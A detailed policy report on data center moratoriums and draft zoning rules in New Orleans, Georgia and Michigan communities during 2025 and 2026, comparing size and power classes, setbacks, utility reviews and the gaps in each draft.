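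The staff used the time to set up a working group with the electric utility Entergy, the Sewerage and Water Board, the council's utility office and several city departments. The group met three times between May and July. The Alliance had suggested including community representatives, but the participants named in the staff's report are all from government or the utilities.

The staff published their proposal on July 21. They had concluded that the main effects of data centers fall on utilities, and that these effects grow with size. They therefore divided data centers into four classes by floor area and, for all but the accessory class, electrical demand:

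| Class | Floor area (square feet) | Power | Where the city would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory | Up to 2,000, and no more than 25% of the main use | No limit given | With the main use it serves |
| Small | Up to 20,000 | Up to 5 MW | Most commercial and institutional districts, all industrial districts, most downtown districts |
| Medium | Up to 100,000 | Up to 20 MW | Industrial districts and one downtown district |
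| Large or hyperscale | Over 100,000 | Over 20 MW | Nowhere |

Small and medium data centers would always be conditional uses, so each would need its own approval. Before applying, a developer would have to get Entergy, the water board and the council's utility office to review whether the system could supply the project. An approved data center would need new approval to expand its building or use more electricity or water.

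The staff hoped small data centers would fill empty space. They had seen such centers move into vacant offices and abandoned strip malls elsewhere in the country, and Bryan said they could suit some of downtown's empty offices. The staff also worried that data centers employ too few people to keep downtown streets lively, so they proposed a limit of one per downtown building. They considered allowing medium-sized centers in a second downtown district, with the Plaza Tower site in mind, but decided against it.

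The power limits go further than anything in Madison's draft, because Wisconsin cities have no authority over electricity. They matter most for AI facilities. At the lowest ratio that the planner Nichols reports, 5,000 square feet per megawatt, a conventional data center would reach 100,000 square feet and 20 MW at the same time. At the density of the campus in Saline Township, Michigan, 20 MW would fit in about 24,000 square feet, so a developer building at that density would reach the power limit with most of the allowed floor area unused.

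However, the draft has a gap. It defines a large data center as one that exceeds 100,000 square feet *and* 20 MW. A 60,000-square-foot building that draws 50 MW uses too much power to be medium and has too little floor area to be large, so it fits none of the four classes. The staff presumably meant to prohibit it, and the city probably would anyway, because it treats unlisted uses as prohibited. But Morrell had wanted a definition so that the city would not have to rely on that practice. Changing "and" to "or" would fix the problem.

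### The original project under the July rules

MS Solar Grid Data's plan would almost certainly fail under the staff's proposal. No residential district would allow a data center, so the company would still need commercial zoning. In an ordinary commercial district, it could build a center of at most 20,000 square feet and 5 MW, and only if the council approved it as a conditional use.

It would also have to keep the data center at least 500 feet from any residentially zoned property. With houses next door, that would be very hard unless the plots were large enough to leave the 500 feet empty. People living downtown would not get the same protection, because downtown districts allow apartments but are not residential zones.

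The staff would also prohibit power generation on the site except for backup, so solar panels beside the building could not be its regular supply. At least one person suggested to the staff that data centers with alternative energy should have a separate category. The staff found no other city that had tried this, and New Orleans had concluded in a 2005 interpretation that a building's energy source does not affect how the code classifies its use. A ban on generators makes sense after Memphis, but the draft treats gas turbines and solar panels alike even though they affect neighbors very differently.

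### The council's December proposal

The planning commission seemed ready to approve the staff's plan on July 28, before a small audience, but a procedural problem delayed the vote until August 25. On December 3, Hughes and Morrell proposed a stricter version. It would ban data centers larger than 80,000 square feet and require at least four public meetings on every smaller one, starting with one in the neighborhood. Entergy New Orleans and the Sewerage and Water Board would have to testify about what each project would need from them.

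The other two main provisions were already in the July scheme. The council said in a statement that "no data center would be permitted automatically or by right," and the staff had already made every small and medium center a conditional use. The staff had also included the 500-foot distance from residential zoning. Taken literally, the council's statement goes further than the staff's scheme because it would also cover a hospital's server room, but it more likely refers to data centers that are the principal use of a property.

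The lower cap would not change much for conventional data centers. At Nichols's ratios, an 80,000-square-foot building would hold about 7 to 16 MW of computing equipment, and a 100,000-square-foot building would hold 8 to 20 MW. Both caps are far too small for hyperscale campuses. The council compared its limit with Meta's project in Richland Parish, which it put at about 10 million square feet, or 125 times the cap. In July, the planning staff had given the project's size as 4 million square feet.

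Mckendry does not mention a power limit in the December proposal. If Hughes and Morrell left out the staff's 20 MW limit, their version would be looser on power use, which matters most for the electrical grid. An 80,000-square-foot building that used as much power per square foot as the Saline Township design would draw almost 70 MW, more than three times the staff's limit. The council could still refuse such a project after hearing from Entergy, which it regulates, but it would have to use its own judgment each time.

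The new hearings would let residents learn how much electricity and water a project would use, which people in New Orleans East could not find out in January. In the staff's version, the utilities would review a project before the developer applied, and the public would see a written statement. In the council's version, Entergy and the water board would explain the project's demands at a public hearing before a vote.

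It would also heavily burden the smallest projects. A company that wanted to put servers on half a floor of an office tower would face at least four public meetings and testimony from two utilities, even though the staff found that this use had little effect on its surroundings. Some companies would probably rent space in another parish instead, leaving vacant downtown offices unfilled. Residents who had asked for a complete ban might accept that outcome.

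A joint council committee will hear public comments on the proposal on December 10, and the full council will vote later. If the moratorium runs until the middle of 2027, council members have months to revise the draft, whereas Madison's council will have less than two weeks between its planning commission's vote and the end of its pause. If the moratorium's year began with the January motion, New Orleans has until January 28, four days longer than Madison, and the safest course would be to extend the interim district before then.

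## Roswell and Griffin, Georgia, join the pauses around Atlanta

Roswell, a suburb north of Atlanta on the Chattahoochee River, voted to pause data centers on January 12, 2026, and Griffin, a smaller city south of Atlanta, did the same on January 13. Unlike New Orleans, which was reacting to a particular developer, neither city had a known data center project within its limits.

Roswell and Griffin had reason to expect a data center proposal. A University of Georgia report counted more than 60 data centers operating in the state, 35 under construction and nearly 250 more announced, according to 95.5 WSB's *Roswell becomes latest metro Atlanta city to pause new data centers*. Most of the announced projects are in metro Atlanta, particularly in Fulton County, which includes Roswell, and in Douglas, Fayette and Cobb counties. Georgia therefore had more than four data centers planned or under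 construction for each one in operation, while Pew's estimates for the whole country imply one planned or under construction for every two in operation. That gap is very wide, though the two counts may define data centers differently and developers never build many of the projects they announce.

### Ninety days in Roswell, 180 in Griffin

Roswell's newly seated mayor and council voted unanimously for a 90-day "temporary emergency moratorium" through April 12, FOX 5 Atlanta's *Roswell approves temporary moratorium on new data centers* (2026) reported. The city stopped accepting and approving applications for new data centers while staff reviewed its Unified Development Code, which contains the zoning rules, according to WSB-TV (2026).

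Staff were to study utility use, the power grid and environmental effects, and whether Roswell was a good place for data centers. City officials said the review might not lead to new restrictions or a ban. Derek Wood, a resident who supported the pause, thought a data center would take up too much land for the few people it would employ.

Griffin voted 7-0 for a pause of 180 days, until about July 12. WSB-TV (2026) reported that the pause covers "technological facilities," which include cryptocurrency mines as well as data centers. Both are buildings full of computers that need a lot of power and cooling, so a pause on only one would have encouraged developers to relabel their projects as the other.

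Like Roswell, Griffin stopped both applications and permits, but its code was clearer about whether a developer could build. Officials wrote in the resolution that the code did not specifically allow technological facilities "either by right or special use permit." Even without a moratorium, a developer would have needed the city to change the code, as in New Orleans.

The officials also wrote that data centers were a legitimate land use, which the city could regulate but not prohibit. A code that allows them nowhere amounts to a prohibition, so by their reasoning Griffin needed to write rules. Staff planned to study how other local governments around Atlanta had handled data centers and to address power, water, noise and traffic.

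### Roswell misses its first deadline

Roswell did not finish its rules in 90 days, and the city's meeting documents show that the pause continued. The tracker *Georgia Moratoria* (2026) lists the pause as expired on April 12 "unless extended," but it covers events only through April.

The mayor and council's June 22 agenda included a resolution to extend the moratorium by "an additional 90 days, until September 20," according to Threecap's *Mayor and Council*, a summary of the meeting documents. Those 90 days would start on June 22, so the city evidently considered the pause to be in force until then. The council must have extended it at least once already. Hoodline's *Roswell Doubles Down on Data Center Freeze as City Pumps the Brakes* (2026) reported in early June that staff would ask for a third extension, through June 26. That end date does not fit the agenda and is probably a mistake.

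In the meantime, the council gave initial approval on May 11 to a text amendment that distinguishes warehouses from data centers, according to Citizen Portal's *Roswell council advances multiple Unified Development Code changes*. The small change would make it harder for a developer to get a data center approved under rules written for warehouses.

The main amendment, which would add data centers to the code as a use, went to the Planning Commission 143 days after the January vote, on June 4. Staff had prepared a 27-page research report. The commission unanimously postponed its decision to June 16, according to Threecap's *Planning Commission Special Called Meeting*. Even a recommendation on that date would have left the council only six days to consider it before the pause ran out.

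It is unclear whether the council approved the June resolution, or what it did when September 20 arrived. If it approved the resolution, Roswell's 90-day pause lasted at least 251 days, longer than the 180 days Griffin had initially asked for.

It is also unclear whether Griffin adopted rules in July, extended its pause or let it expire. As of April, city staff were considering special use permits. If the pause expired without new rules, developers would still have had no way to get approval under the old code. But a developer who sued could have quoted the city's statement that it could not ban data centers altogether.

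### The pauses around them

Griffin's resolution mentioned that "many Georgia cities and counties" had already adopted moratoriums. The table lists some of them and a few later ones. Most of the dates are from the Georgia tracker.

| Place | First vote | First term | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coweta County | May 2025 | 180 days | Expired November 3; permanent rules December 16 |
| DeKalb County | June 25, 2025 | 100 days | Extended repeatedly |
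| Clayton County | September 3, 2025 | Through December 31 | Extended to June 29, 2026 |
| Social Circle | September 15, 2025 | 90 days | Extended 90 days, then permanent rules |
| Troup County | September 16, 2025 | 90 days | Listed as expired in April 2026 |
| LaGrange | September 23, 2025 | 180 days | Listed as expired in April 2026 |
| Athens-Clarke County | December 2, 2025 | Through March 6, 2026 | Extended to June 5; permanent rules April 7 |
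| Covington | January 5, 2026 | Through July 4 | Code rewrite under consideration in April |
| Roswell | January 12, 2026 | 90 days | Extended to June; further extension proposed |
| Griffin | January 13, 2026 | 180 days | Unclear |
| Fayetteville | January 29, 2026 | 90 days | Banned in every district by March 5 |
| Cobb County | February 24, 2026 | Up to 180 days | Extended to February 24, 2027 |
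| Marietta | July 2026 | Through December | Extended through 2027 |

Unlike Roswell and Griffin, many of these governments were dealing with specific proposals. Troup County was considering Project West, a $9.7 billion data center that would use nearly 600 MW. Covington had received requests for annexation and development, and officials worried that the city was treating data centers as allowed by right in industrial zones.

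The pauses in Coweta County and Fayetteville led to opposite results. Coweta had two large proposals when it stopped accepting applications. Its 180-day pause expired six weeks before commissioners adopted permanent rules. On April 7, 2026, they voted 3-2 to rezone 829 acres, with 17 conditions, for Project Sail, one of the two proposals. Its developer plans about 4.3 million square feet and 900 MW.

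Fayetteville took 35 days to ban new data centers in every zoning district. Its planning commission had rejected a proposal from Crow Holdings two days before the pause began, and the company dropped its appeal in March. The city probably moved so quickly because a ban is much easier to write than a set of standards. But Griffin's officials believed that a Georgia city could not legally prohibit data centers altogether, which would make Fayetteville's ban unlawful.

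Some lists of local moratoriums include Atlanta, such as the one in WSB-TV's report on Roswell, but the city's restrictions are permanent zoning rules. The City Council banned new data centers within half a mile of transit stops and the Beltline, a loop of trails around the city center, around 2024, according to *Atlanta banned data centers in most of the city* (Hansen, 2026). The city tightened its rules further in 2025, but the data center company Digital Realty has still been pursuing a project there, arguing that data centers near city centers serve a unique purpose.

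### DeKalb County's rules, still a draft

DeKalb County had far more time than Roswell and wrote much more detailed rules, but commissioners kept extending its pause. In December 2025, county staff drafted a resolution to continue the moratorium for another 100 days, until March 26, according to DeKalb County's *Data Center Moratorium Extension* (2025). Commissioner Ted Terry wanted 12 months and a study of health and environmental effects, but the board rejected the motion 4-3. It then voted unanimously for six months, which Commissioner LaDena Bolton called a "great compromise," as AJC's *DeKalb extends data center moratorium 6 months* (2025) reported.

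The board was due to consider permanent rules on January 27, 2026. Terry said that if commissioners approved them, there would be no reason to keep the moratorium for another five months. The commissioners had not adopted the rules by the end of April, and in June they voted 5-2 to extend the pause again, according to Hoodline's *DeKalb Slams Brakes on Data Center Boom After 5-2 Vote* (2026).

The January draft, published by DeKalb County (2026), sorts data centers into five classes. It requires what Georgia calls a special land use permit for some of them:

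| Class | Size (square feet) | Own substation | Industrial districts | Office districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory | Under 2,000 | Not specified | Not allowed as an accessory use | By right |
| Minor | Under 20,000 | No | By right | Special permit |
| Medium | 20,000 to 99,999 | Optional | By right | Special permit |
| Major | 100,000 to 499,999 | Yes | Special permit | Not allowed |
| Campus | 500,000 or more | Not specified | Special permit | Not allowed |

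Six months later, New Orleans's planners proposed the same thresholds of 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000 square feet. They may have borrowed them from DeKalb, or both may have used the same model. New Orleans added limits in megawatts, while DeKalb's draft instead distinguishes data centers by whether they have their own substation, which reduces high-voltage electricity to a level the building can use.

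A substation is a rough sign of heavy electrical demand, but the draft makes little use of it. A medium data center could have its own substation and still go into an industrial district by right. But DeKalb's planners count outdoor equipment, including substations and mechanical yards, toward a data center's square footage, so a developer could not stay in a smaller class by moving machinery outdoors.

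In industrial districts, the draft requires 500 feet between a data center and residential or mixed-use land, county parks or trails. The distance from homes falls to 300 feet where a major road runs along the boundary. Major and campus data centers must also be half a mile from high-capacity transit stops. The county commissioners could reduce the distances from homes and parks when they grant a special permit. Small data centers in industrial districts do not need one, so a campus could be closer to homes than a 15,000-square-foot building.

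The draft would also let some large projects avoid the special permit. A developer could build even a campus by right on a disused industrial site if the site had no active business license in the previous six months, was at least 500 feet from homes (with an exception for major roads), and met several other conditions. The project could expand the existing building footprint or paved area by no more than 25 percent. County staff would review the plans without a vote by the commissioners.

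This would encourage developers to reuse old warehouses and factories instead of clearing undeveloped land. It would also deny residents a public hearing on some of the projects they care about most. Many who spoke in December wanted no large data centers, and some thought 500 feet was far too close to homes.

The remaining rules deal mostly with how data centers operate. Noise at the property line could not exceed 65 decibels during the day or 55 at night. Operators could use generators only as backup and test them for no more than 10 hours a month. Cooling systems would have to recirculate their water without evaporation. Applicants would have to submit plans for their water and energy use, including renewable sources to offset at least 10 percent of their power.

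DeKalb has only two existing data centers, of 3,350 and 88,000 square feet. Residents worried most about a proposed campus of about a million square feet near Ellenwood, on the county's southern edge. It would be more than 11 times the size of the larger existing center, so the county, like Madison, had no local example of the kind of project it was trying to regulate.

### Why short pauses became long ones

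Roswell's delays were mostly procedural, and rushing a text amendment can mean having to redo it. Jones County, Georgia, adopted zoning amendments in September 2025 but had to rescind them because it had not given proper public notice. It then adopted a moratorium and started over.

An initial 90-day pause may have been too short. Cherokee County, north of Atlanta, had no dedicated data center ordinance when commissioners voted in August 2026 to more than double its pause, according to WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026). Cobb County officials had given no timetable for their proposed rules when the county extended its pause to February 2027, according to East Cobb News' *Cobb extends data center moratorium with code changes coming*.

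In DeKalb, the planning commission had approved a version of the rules in November 2025, and county staff had a full draft ready for the January hearing. But the county was short of time, and residents and commissioners still disagreed about what it should allow. Two of the county's five community councils, which advise on zoning, had voted against an earlier version in August 2025, and one complained that the earlier version did not regulate data centers enough.

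Marietta, the seat of Cobb County, also had rules ready. Its council could have ended the moratorium on November 12, 2026, and limited data centers to heavily industrial areas, where each would need a special permit. Mayor Steve Tumlin said a hyperscale campus was "really off the table" because the local utility could not support a project above 20 MW, according to 95.5 WSB's *As Georgia communities restrict data centers, one city considers lifting its ban* (2026).

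Residents told the council they were worried about data centers and about how the city had handled the discussion. Council members then voted unanimously to extend the pause through 2027, according to 95.5 WSB's *Marietta City Council unanimously extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026). Extending the pause was probably easier politically than adopting the rules, because the rules would have allowed some data centers and the extension delayed that choice for another year.

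Marietta's pause did not apply to an 18 MW data center that Prime Storage had already proposed, and the city approved that project in 2026. It was close to the largest data center that the mayor thought the utility could handle.

Adopting rules did not end the debate in Athens-Clarke County either. On April 7, 2026, the county replaced its moratorium with rules that allow data centers in heavy industrial zones. At the same meeting, commissioners asked planners to draft further rules, including limits on size and clustering, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026). This is better than another extension because the county has some protections while it works on the rest.

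### The attempt at a statewide halt

Some Georgia lawmakers wanted to pause data center construction statewide. In *House Bill 1012*, Romman, Ridley and colleagues (2026) proposed barring counties, cities and other local authorities from issuing permits, licenses or certificates for building a data center until March 1, 2027. They called data centers "a valuable economic resource" but wanted the state to first understand their effects on natural resources and the environment.

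The halt would have begun when the governor approved the bill or let it become law unsigned. But the sponsors exempted permits issued before July 1, 2026, so in practice the halt would have started on that date and lasted eight months.

The bill defined data centers more broadly than most local pauses did. It included any facility that houses working servers and is built to cool, secure and connect data, with no minimum size and no explicit exemption for accessory uses. A company adding a server room to an office might have had to argue that the law did not apply. But the bill covered only permits, licenses and certificates, so counties could presumably have kept rezoning land for data centers.

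A statewide halt would have kept developers from avoiding a local pause by moving to the next county. It would also have given Roswell and Griffin more time to write rules without voting on extensions. But it would have overridden places like Coweta County, where commissioners had already adopted rules and were willing to approve a project.

The bill evidently did not become law. It would have barred Georgia cities from issuing construction permits for data centers until March 2027, yet Marietta's council considered reopening the city to them in November 2026.

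## Northville, Saline, Oneida Township and Solon Township, Michigan

The board of Saline Township, a rural community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, refused in 2025 to rezone farmland for a hyperscale data center, but had to accept the project after the developer sued. The neighboring City of Saline cited the township's experience when it adopted a moratorium on data centers in January 2026. Northville and Oneida Township adopted moratoriums the same month, and Solon Township followed in February. None of the four had a known data center application at the time.

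### How Saline Township came to accept a data center

Related Digital is developing the campus for OpenAI and Oracle. According to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center*, the company sued after the township board denied the rezoning, arguing that the denial violated Michigan's restriction on exclusionary zoning (zoning that entirely shuts out a lawful land use). The two sides quickly settled, so no court ruled on that argument.

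Under the settlement, the township had to let the project go ahead. Related Digital pledged to invest $10 million in the township, protect the area's water and set up a fund to dismantle the facility and restore the site after it closes. The settlement valued the project at $4.8 billion, so the $10 million is about 0.2 percent of that.

Other communities could see that a vote against a rezoning might not survive a lawsuit. A township could better defend against a claim of exclusionary zoning if its code allowed data centers somewhere, so officials had a reason to write rules before a developer arrived.

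The settlement also required the township to approve a property tax break. Oracle asked for a 50 percent reduction for 12 years on a project that it now valued at $43 billion. The board could no longer stop the data center, but on July 14, 2026, it applied the tax break to only $4.8 billion of that value, the figure in the settlement. The township will presumably tax the rest, almost 90 percent of the project's value, in full. The board also added a clawback, which lets local governments demand repayment if the companies fail to meet certain conditions.

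By then construction was well under way. At a tense township meeting on April 8, a consulting engineer said roads were in place and several foundations were in progress, The Sun Times News (2026) reported. The project's partners held a ceremonial groundbreaking on June 1.

On June 10 the Saline Township board adopted a one-year moratorium on industrial development that exempts renewable energy, while it works on its zoning rules. The township clerk did not expect the moratorium to affect the data center. The developer had most of its county and state permits, but the state was still reviewing the permits for the site's water and wastewater treatment plants, according to The Sun Times News' *Saline Township Approves Industrial Moratorium as Data Center Work Continues* (2026).

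The township now mostly supervises the work. Two of its inspectors visit the site daily, and officials have followed up on reports of trucks using the wrong roads and of a lighting problem. They have asked for more frequent groundwater data and plan to have the developer pay for an independent acoustics engineer to check its noise studies.

The June moratorium can still stop a second campus, or other industry that follows the first. The township might have started sooner on the planning and zoning it would need to control another data center, but at the April meeting the board shelved proposals for help with its master plan and for consolidating its zoning ordinance. Members of the public, distrustful because of the first data center, had objected to the proposals.

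### The City of Saline prepares for what might follow

Saline's city council voted unanimously on January 12, 2026, to pause data centers for a year. Council member Jim Dell'Orco said the pause was a wise way to prevent overdevelopment, "given what Saline township has experienced." The Sun Times News' *City of Saline Passes Temporary Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reported that the city may not consider or approve data centers, or accept applications for them, during the year.

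The city's zoning ordinance did not address data centers. In its resolution, the council told staff to study the law and propose amendments to the zoning ordinance, other city ordinances or both. City Manager Dan Swallow said the goal was to bring the new language forward within the year.

Dell'Orco also wanted the city to consider the businesses that a huge campus next door could attract, such as battery storage, construction, solar and wind companies, which might look for space in the city's industrial parks. These seem more likely than a second hyperscale campus inside the city, but the moratorium covers only data centers, so a battery storage company could still apply. Meridian Township, east of Lansing, included battery storage in the six-month pause it adopted in May, according to WKAR's *Meridian Township is officially putting a pause on any data centers* (2026).

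Saline's pause expires on January 12, 2027, unless the council lifts it sooner. Swallow said the council could extend it, but only if the city had made progress toward adopting rules.

### Northville acts before anyone applies

Northville, a small city in Detroit's western suburbs, voted about a week before Saline. The council unanimously approved a 12-month pause on data centers and similar industrial facilities, according to WXYZ's *Northville City Council unanimously approves 12-month data center moratorium* (2026). The tracker *Michigan Moratoria* dates the vote to January 7, while WKAR's *Michigan Data Center Tracker* (2026) gives January 6. The earlier date is more likely, because the images in WXYZ's report are from the evening of January 6.

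The council had noticed two projects in nearby townships: a hyperscale proposal in Lyon Township, which residents were protesting, and the developer Panattoni's plan to build on about 280 acres in Van Buren Township. The Eagle's *Northville approves moratorium on data center construction* (2026) reported that Justin Quagliata, the city's community development director, told the council that other communities were trying to write rules after receiving proposals. Northville's ordinance did not define large data centers, which he said could lead to legal disputes.

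Lyon Township's later experience supports Quagliata's point. The township adopted a 180-day pause in May 2026, but it had already approved Project Flex, a 1.8-million-square-foot campus. The pause stopped only new applications, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking*.

In November 2025, Pittsfield Township, near Ann Arbor, paused data centers for six months without an application on file, so WXYZ was wrong to call Northville the first community in southeast Michigan to act before a proposal emerged.

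Northville's planners were to review the ordinance and recommend changes to the planning commission, which would pass them on to the council. Councilman Andrew Krenz wanted the new rules to describe a project's infrastructure and not just the name of the business, so that an existing company could not rebrand itself to fit a permitted use. A similar problem arose in New Orleans East, where a data center was proposed as offices. A rule based on electrical demand and cooling equipment would be much harder to avoid.

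Mayor Brian Turnbull was more concerned about water, and did not want the city's four rivers "sucked down" to cool computers. The pause lasts until early January 2027, unless the council finishes sooner or extends it. During that time, the city will decide which of these concerns to address in its ordinance.

### Oneida Township hears from a farmer

Oneida Charter Township, near Grand Ledge in the Lansing area, saw signs of interest earlier than Northville did. A farmer told the township that someone had asked to buy his land for a data center. "We were alerted and we wanted to act right away," Supervisor Rick Jones said, according to FOX 47 News' *Oneida Township puts 6-month hold on data center projects to craft guidelines*.

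The Oneida Township board asked the planning commission to start work on a permanent data center ordinance during comments at the end of its December 9, 2025 meeting, according to Oneida Charter Township's *DRAFT 2025 12 09 Draft Regular Board Meeting updated* (2026). Three weeks later, the board discussed an attorney's opinion and voted to prepare a moratorium. Oneida Charter Township's *2025 12 30 Draft Regular Board Meeting* (2026) lists one person present besides the board.

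Oneida Township's board most likely adopted its data center moratorium on January 13, 2026. It held a regular meeting that day, and Oneida Charter Township's *DRAFT 2026 02 10 Regular Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) contain no vote on a moratorium. FOX 47 News reported that the decision was unanimous and stopped all data center permits and approvals for six months, which would run to about July 13.

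Jones thought data centers were probably needed, but said "you can't put them just anywhere," and preferred industrial land to farmland. He did not want to keep them out of the country, or necessarily out of the township. The township had no data centers, and residents were worried about noise, water and electricity.

By March the planning commission had a draft ordinance. Oneida Charter Township's *DRAFT 2026 03 10 Regular Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the commission planned to begin discussing it in April, when the pause would be about half over. That left the commission about three months to finish the draft, hold a hearing and send a recommendation to the board. The commission was also revising the zoning ordinance's chapter on special land uses as part of a broader update.

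The pause could have been long enough to adopt the ordinance, since a draft already existed and the subject had not drawn large crowds. The March meeting lasted 33 minutes and also covered other business. It is unclear whether the board adopted the ordinance or extended the pause in July. If it did neither, a developer could have applied under the old code from mid-July.

### Solon Township's pause dates from February

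The Solon Township that paused data centers is in Kent County, north of Grand Rapids and next to the city of Cedar Springs. Michigan has another Solon Township in Leelanau County. The Kent County township's board adopted the pause on February 9, 2026, though some accounts place it in January.

The confusion probably comes from a January 28 vote in which the planning commission recommended a 90-day pause. FOX 17 covered the vote under the headline *Solon Township Planning Commission approves 90-day moratorium on data centers*, although the article explained that the board still had to consider the recommendation. The commission's chair also told a resident this at the meeting, according to Solon Township's *PC Minutes Jan 28th 2026* (2026).

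Residents had first come to the township board on January 12, shortly after a local newspaper reported that developers were looking at land there. Supervisor Robert Ellick said the township had received no application. A representative of Dermody Group told the audience that he was working with The Right Place, a regional economic development agency, to find sites, but had no plans to apply yet. One site under consideration was farmland west of Highway 131, behind a neighborhood for people aged 55 and over.

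Hardly anyone supported the idea. According to Solon Township's *January 12 2026 Board Mtg Minutes* (2026), trustee Mark Hoskins said the owners were going to sell the land and asked whether residents wanted 700 homes there instead, and most of the audience said yes. At the later planning meeting, one of the few people to speak in favor said that everyone used data centers when they watched Netflix.

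The township's attorney told the planning commission that the zoning ordinance did not address very large data centers. The commission thought 90 days was enough time to study them, but many residents disagreed. One recalled that the township had paused development for a year in 2017 when a builder proposed condominiums, and asked whether a hyperscale data center deserved less scrutiny.

The board doubled the recommended length to six months and approved the pause 5-0, according to Solon Township's *February 9 2026 Board Mtg Minutes* (2026). Ellick voted for it but insisted he was neutral, saying, "I couldn't care less if I have a data center." Someone neutral could still want rules for data centers, though the remark may not have reassured opponents.

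### Solon Township's fifth draft

The township's attorney wrote the rules, and a subcommittee revised them after meeting with residents. The version that went to the planning commission in May, Solon Township's *Draft 5 Zoning Ordinance Amendment regarding Data Centers* (2026), classifies data centers mainly by electrical demand. Residents described the approvals each class would need in light-industrial areas:

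| Class | Power | Other features | Approval in light-industrial areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory | Up to 5 MW | Serves the property's main use | Not described |
| Small | Under 5 MW | Under 20,000 square feet | By right |
| Medium | 5 to 99 MW | | Special approval |
| Hyperscale | 100 MW or more | Typically 5,000 or more servers | Special approval |

The draft would require a site plan even for projects allowed by right. Cryptocurrency mines would follow the same size classes.

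Many conventional data centers just below 5 MW would fit neither the small nor the medium class, a flaw like the one in New Orleans's July draft. A 4.5 MW data center draws too little power to count as medium, but at the ratio the planner Nichols reports, it would need at least 22,500 square feet, which is too large to count as small. The township could fix this by defining the small class by power alone.

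One resident found a more serious gap in the draft, which apparently did not stop a developer from building several small data centers side by side, each approved by right, and connecting them into one large facility. Madison's planners proposed a 1,000-foot separation to prevent something similar. The same resident calculated that 5 MW was about twice the combined demand of every home in the township, so even one "small" center would be a large new customer.

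The draft sets a strict noise limit of 45 decibels at the property line at any time, 10 decibels below the nighttime limit in DeKalb County's draft. Operators would normally have to enclose their cooling equipment and generators. The planning commission could lower the limit if neighbors can hear a steady hum, though one speaker complained that the rules did not mention low-frequency noise. Another resident wanted the limits to be "iron clad," but the commission could also set a different limit, potentially a higher one, when it grants special approval.

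Data centers would have to be at least 500 feet from any lot in a residential district and 250 feet from other lots. These distances would restrict small projects more than large ones. A square, one-story building of 20,000 square feet would need a lot of more than nine acres, even far from any residential district. An 800-acre campus could leave 500 feet on every side and still have about 550 acres to build on.

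Developers would have to use a closed loop or recycled water if they cool with water. They would also have to show that the project would not raise residents' electricity costs, which would be very hard for any one company to prove. Before approval, they would have to pay for independent studies of the project's effects on things like traffic, groundwater and nearby wells, and submit a plan for removing the data center and restoring the land, with a bond or other security to cover the cost.

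### Forty speakers and another six months

About 40 people spoke at the planning commission's hearing on June 24, and none wanted a data center. Most asked the township to extend the moratorium, strengthen the draft or hire outside experts, according to Solon Township's *Planning Commission Meeting Minutes June 24th 2026* (2026). Several were angry that township officials had signed a nondisclosure agreement. One said public records showed that The Right Place had approached leaders in Cedar Springs in October 2024, more than 14 months before residents learned of the idea from the newspaper.

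Speakers also criticized the draft's size limit, which they said would allow projects of up to 800 acres, four times the township's limit for solar farms. One resident said the landowners at the likely site had about 775 acres, 572 of them in Solon Township, and took the limit as a sign that the attorney had written the rules to suit The Right Place.

The numbers make it look as if the attorney had this site in mind. But the aim may have been to guard against a lawsuit, because a limit too low for the only known project would be easier to attack as exclusionary zoning. Some of the draft's critics understood this risk. A retired engineer who had volunteered to help said that the township could not simply say no, but could set the highest standards and require continuous monitoring. Another speaker warned that exclusionary zoning was "where Saline lost."

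The president of the Rogue River Watershed Partners, a conservation group, welcomed the cooling requirement and asked for a 200-foot building setback from streams, 50 feet of vegetation along their banks, and rules to let stormwater soak into the ground. These requirements would protect trout streams without ruling out a data center.

The commission sent the draft back to its subcommittee and asked for a new version by July 22. On July 13, the township board extended the pause to February 9, 2027, for a total of one year. The extension covers zoning and building reviews for both data centers and cryptocurrency mines, according to the *Michigan Data Center Project Tracker* (2026) from Baldori Law, a Michigan firm with a data center practice. The tracker, revised in September, lists the May draft as the latest version identified.

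The extension gives the subcommittee time to fix the size classes and the gap that could allow clusters of small centers. It also lets the township see whether state lawmakers pass any of the data center bills that residents asked it to wait for. The board would need to adopt the rules or extend the pause again by early February, about a month after the pauses in Northville and Saline are due to end.

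### Mason writes rules in four weeks and then repeals them

The council in Mason, a small city south of Lansing, moved quickly. On January 5, 2026, after hours of emotional public comment, it voted 4-2 for a pause on data centers through mid-March and advanced rules for a new zoning district, WKAR (2026) reported. Like the other communities, Mason had no project proposed within its limits.

The council adopted the rules, Ordinance 266, on February 2. The ordinance created a "Technology Innovation" (M-3) district with standards for the size, location and noise of data centers. The pause ended the next day, after about four weeks. Roswell, Georgia, whose code also lacked data center rules, took more than four months just to get its main amendment to the planning commission.

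Opponents called Mason's new ordinance "dangerously inadequate" and wanted to replace it with one that offered more protection, according to WKAR (2026). The city's charter lets voters challenge an ordinance by petition. WKAR (2026) reported in February that the organizers had aimed for 1,200 signatures. They needed 600 and collected 755 valid ones, according to Baldori Law.

The petition suspended the ordinance, and the council had to either repeal it or hold a public vote in November. According to FOX 47 News' *Mason residents gather signatures to suspend M3 zoning ordinance, forcing council decision*, City Manager Deborah Stuart pointed out that the suspension left Mason with no additional protections against a data center. On March 16 the council repealed the ordinance by another 4-2 vote. FOX 47 News' *Mason City Council votes to repeal data center ordinance* described the city as "back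 to square one."

The repeal was a victory for the petitioners, but after it, neither the pause nor the new rules were in force. A developer would face the same zoning code that the council had considered inadequate in January. The council could have avoided this by keeping the moratorium until the deadline for petitions had passed, or by adopting a new pause along with the repeal.

A developer became interested, and Mason tried to reach an agreement with neighboring Vevay Township over land for a data center with a minimum taxable investment of $500 million. City officials projected $7.6 million a year in new tax revenue, compared with the $4.3 million Mason was collecting in property taxes. The agreement would have included noise, screening and distance rules from the repealed ordinance, according to Baldori Law. The township refused, partly because nobody had identified the company that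 would use the data center.

The landowner then applied to have the property annexed to Mason, the city reported in August. The State Boundary Commission, which handles annexations, was still checking whether the application was complete. If the township had accepted the agreement, residents would have regained some of the protections they lost with the repeal. Annexation might not include those protections, though it would not by itself approve the data center.

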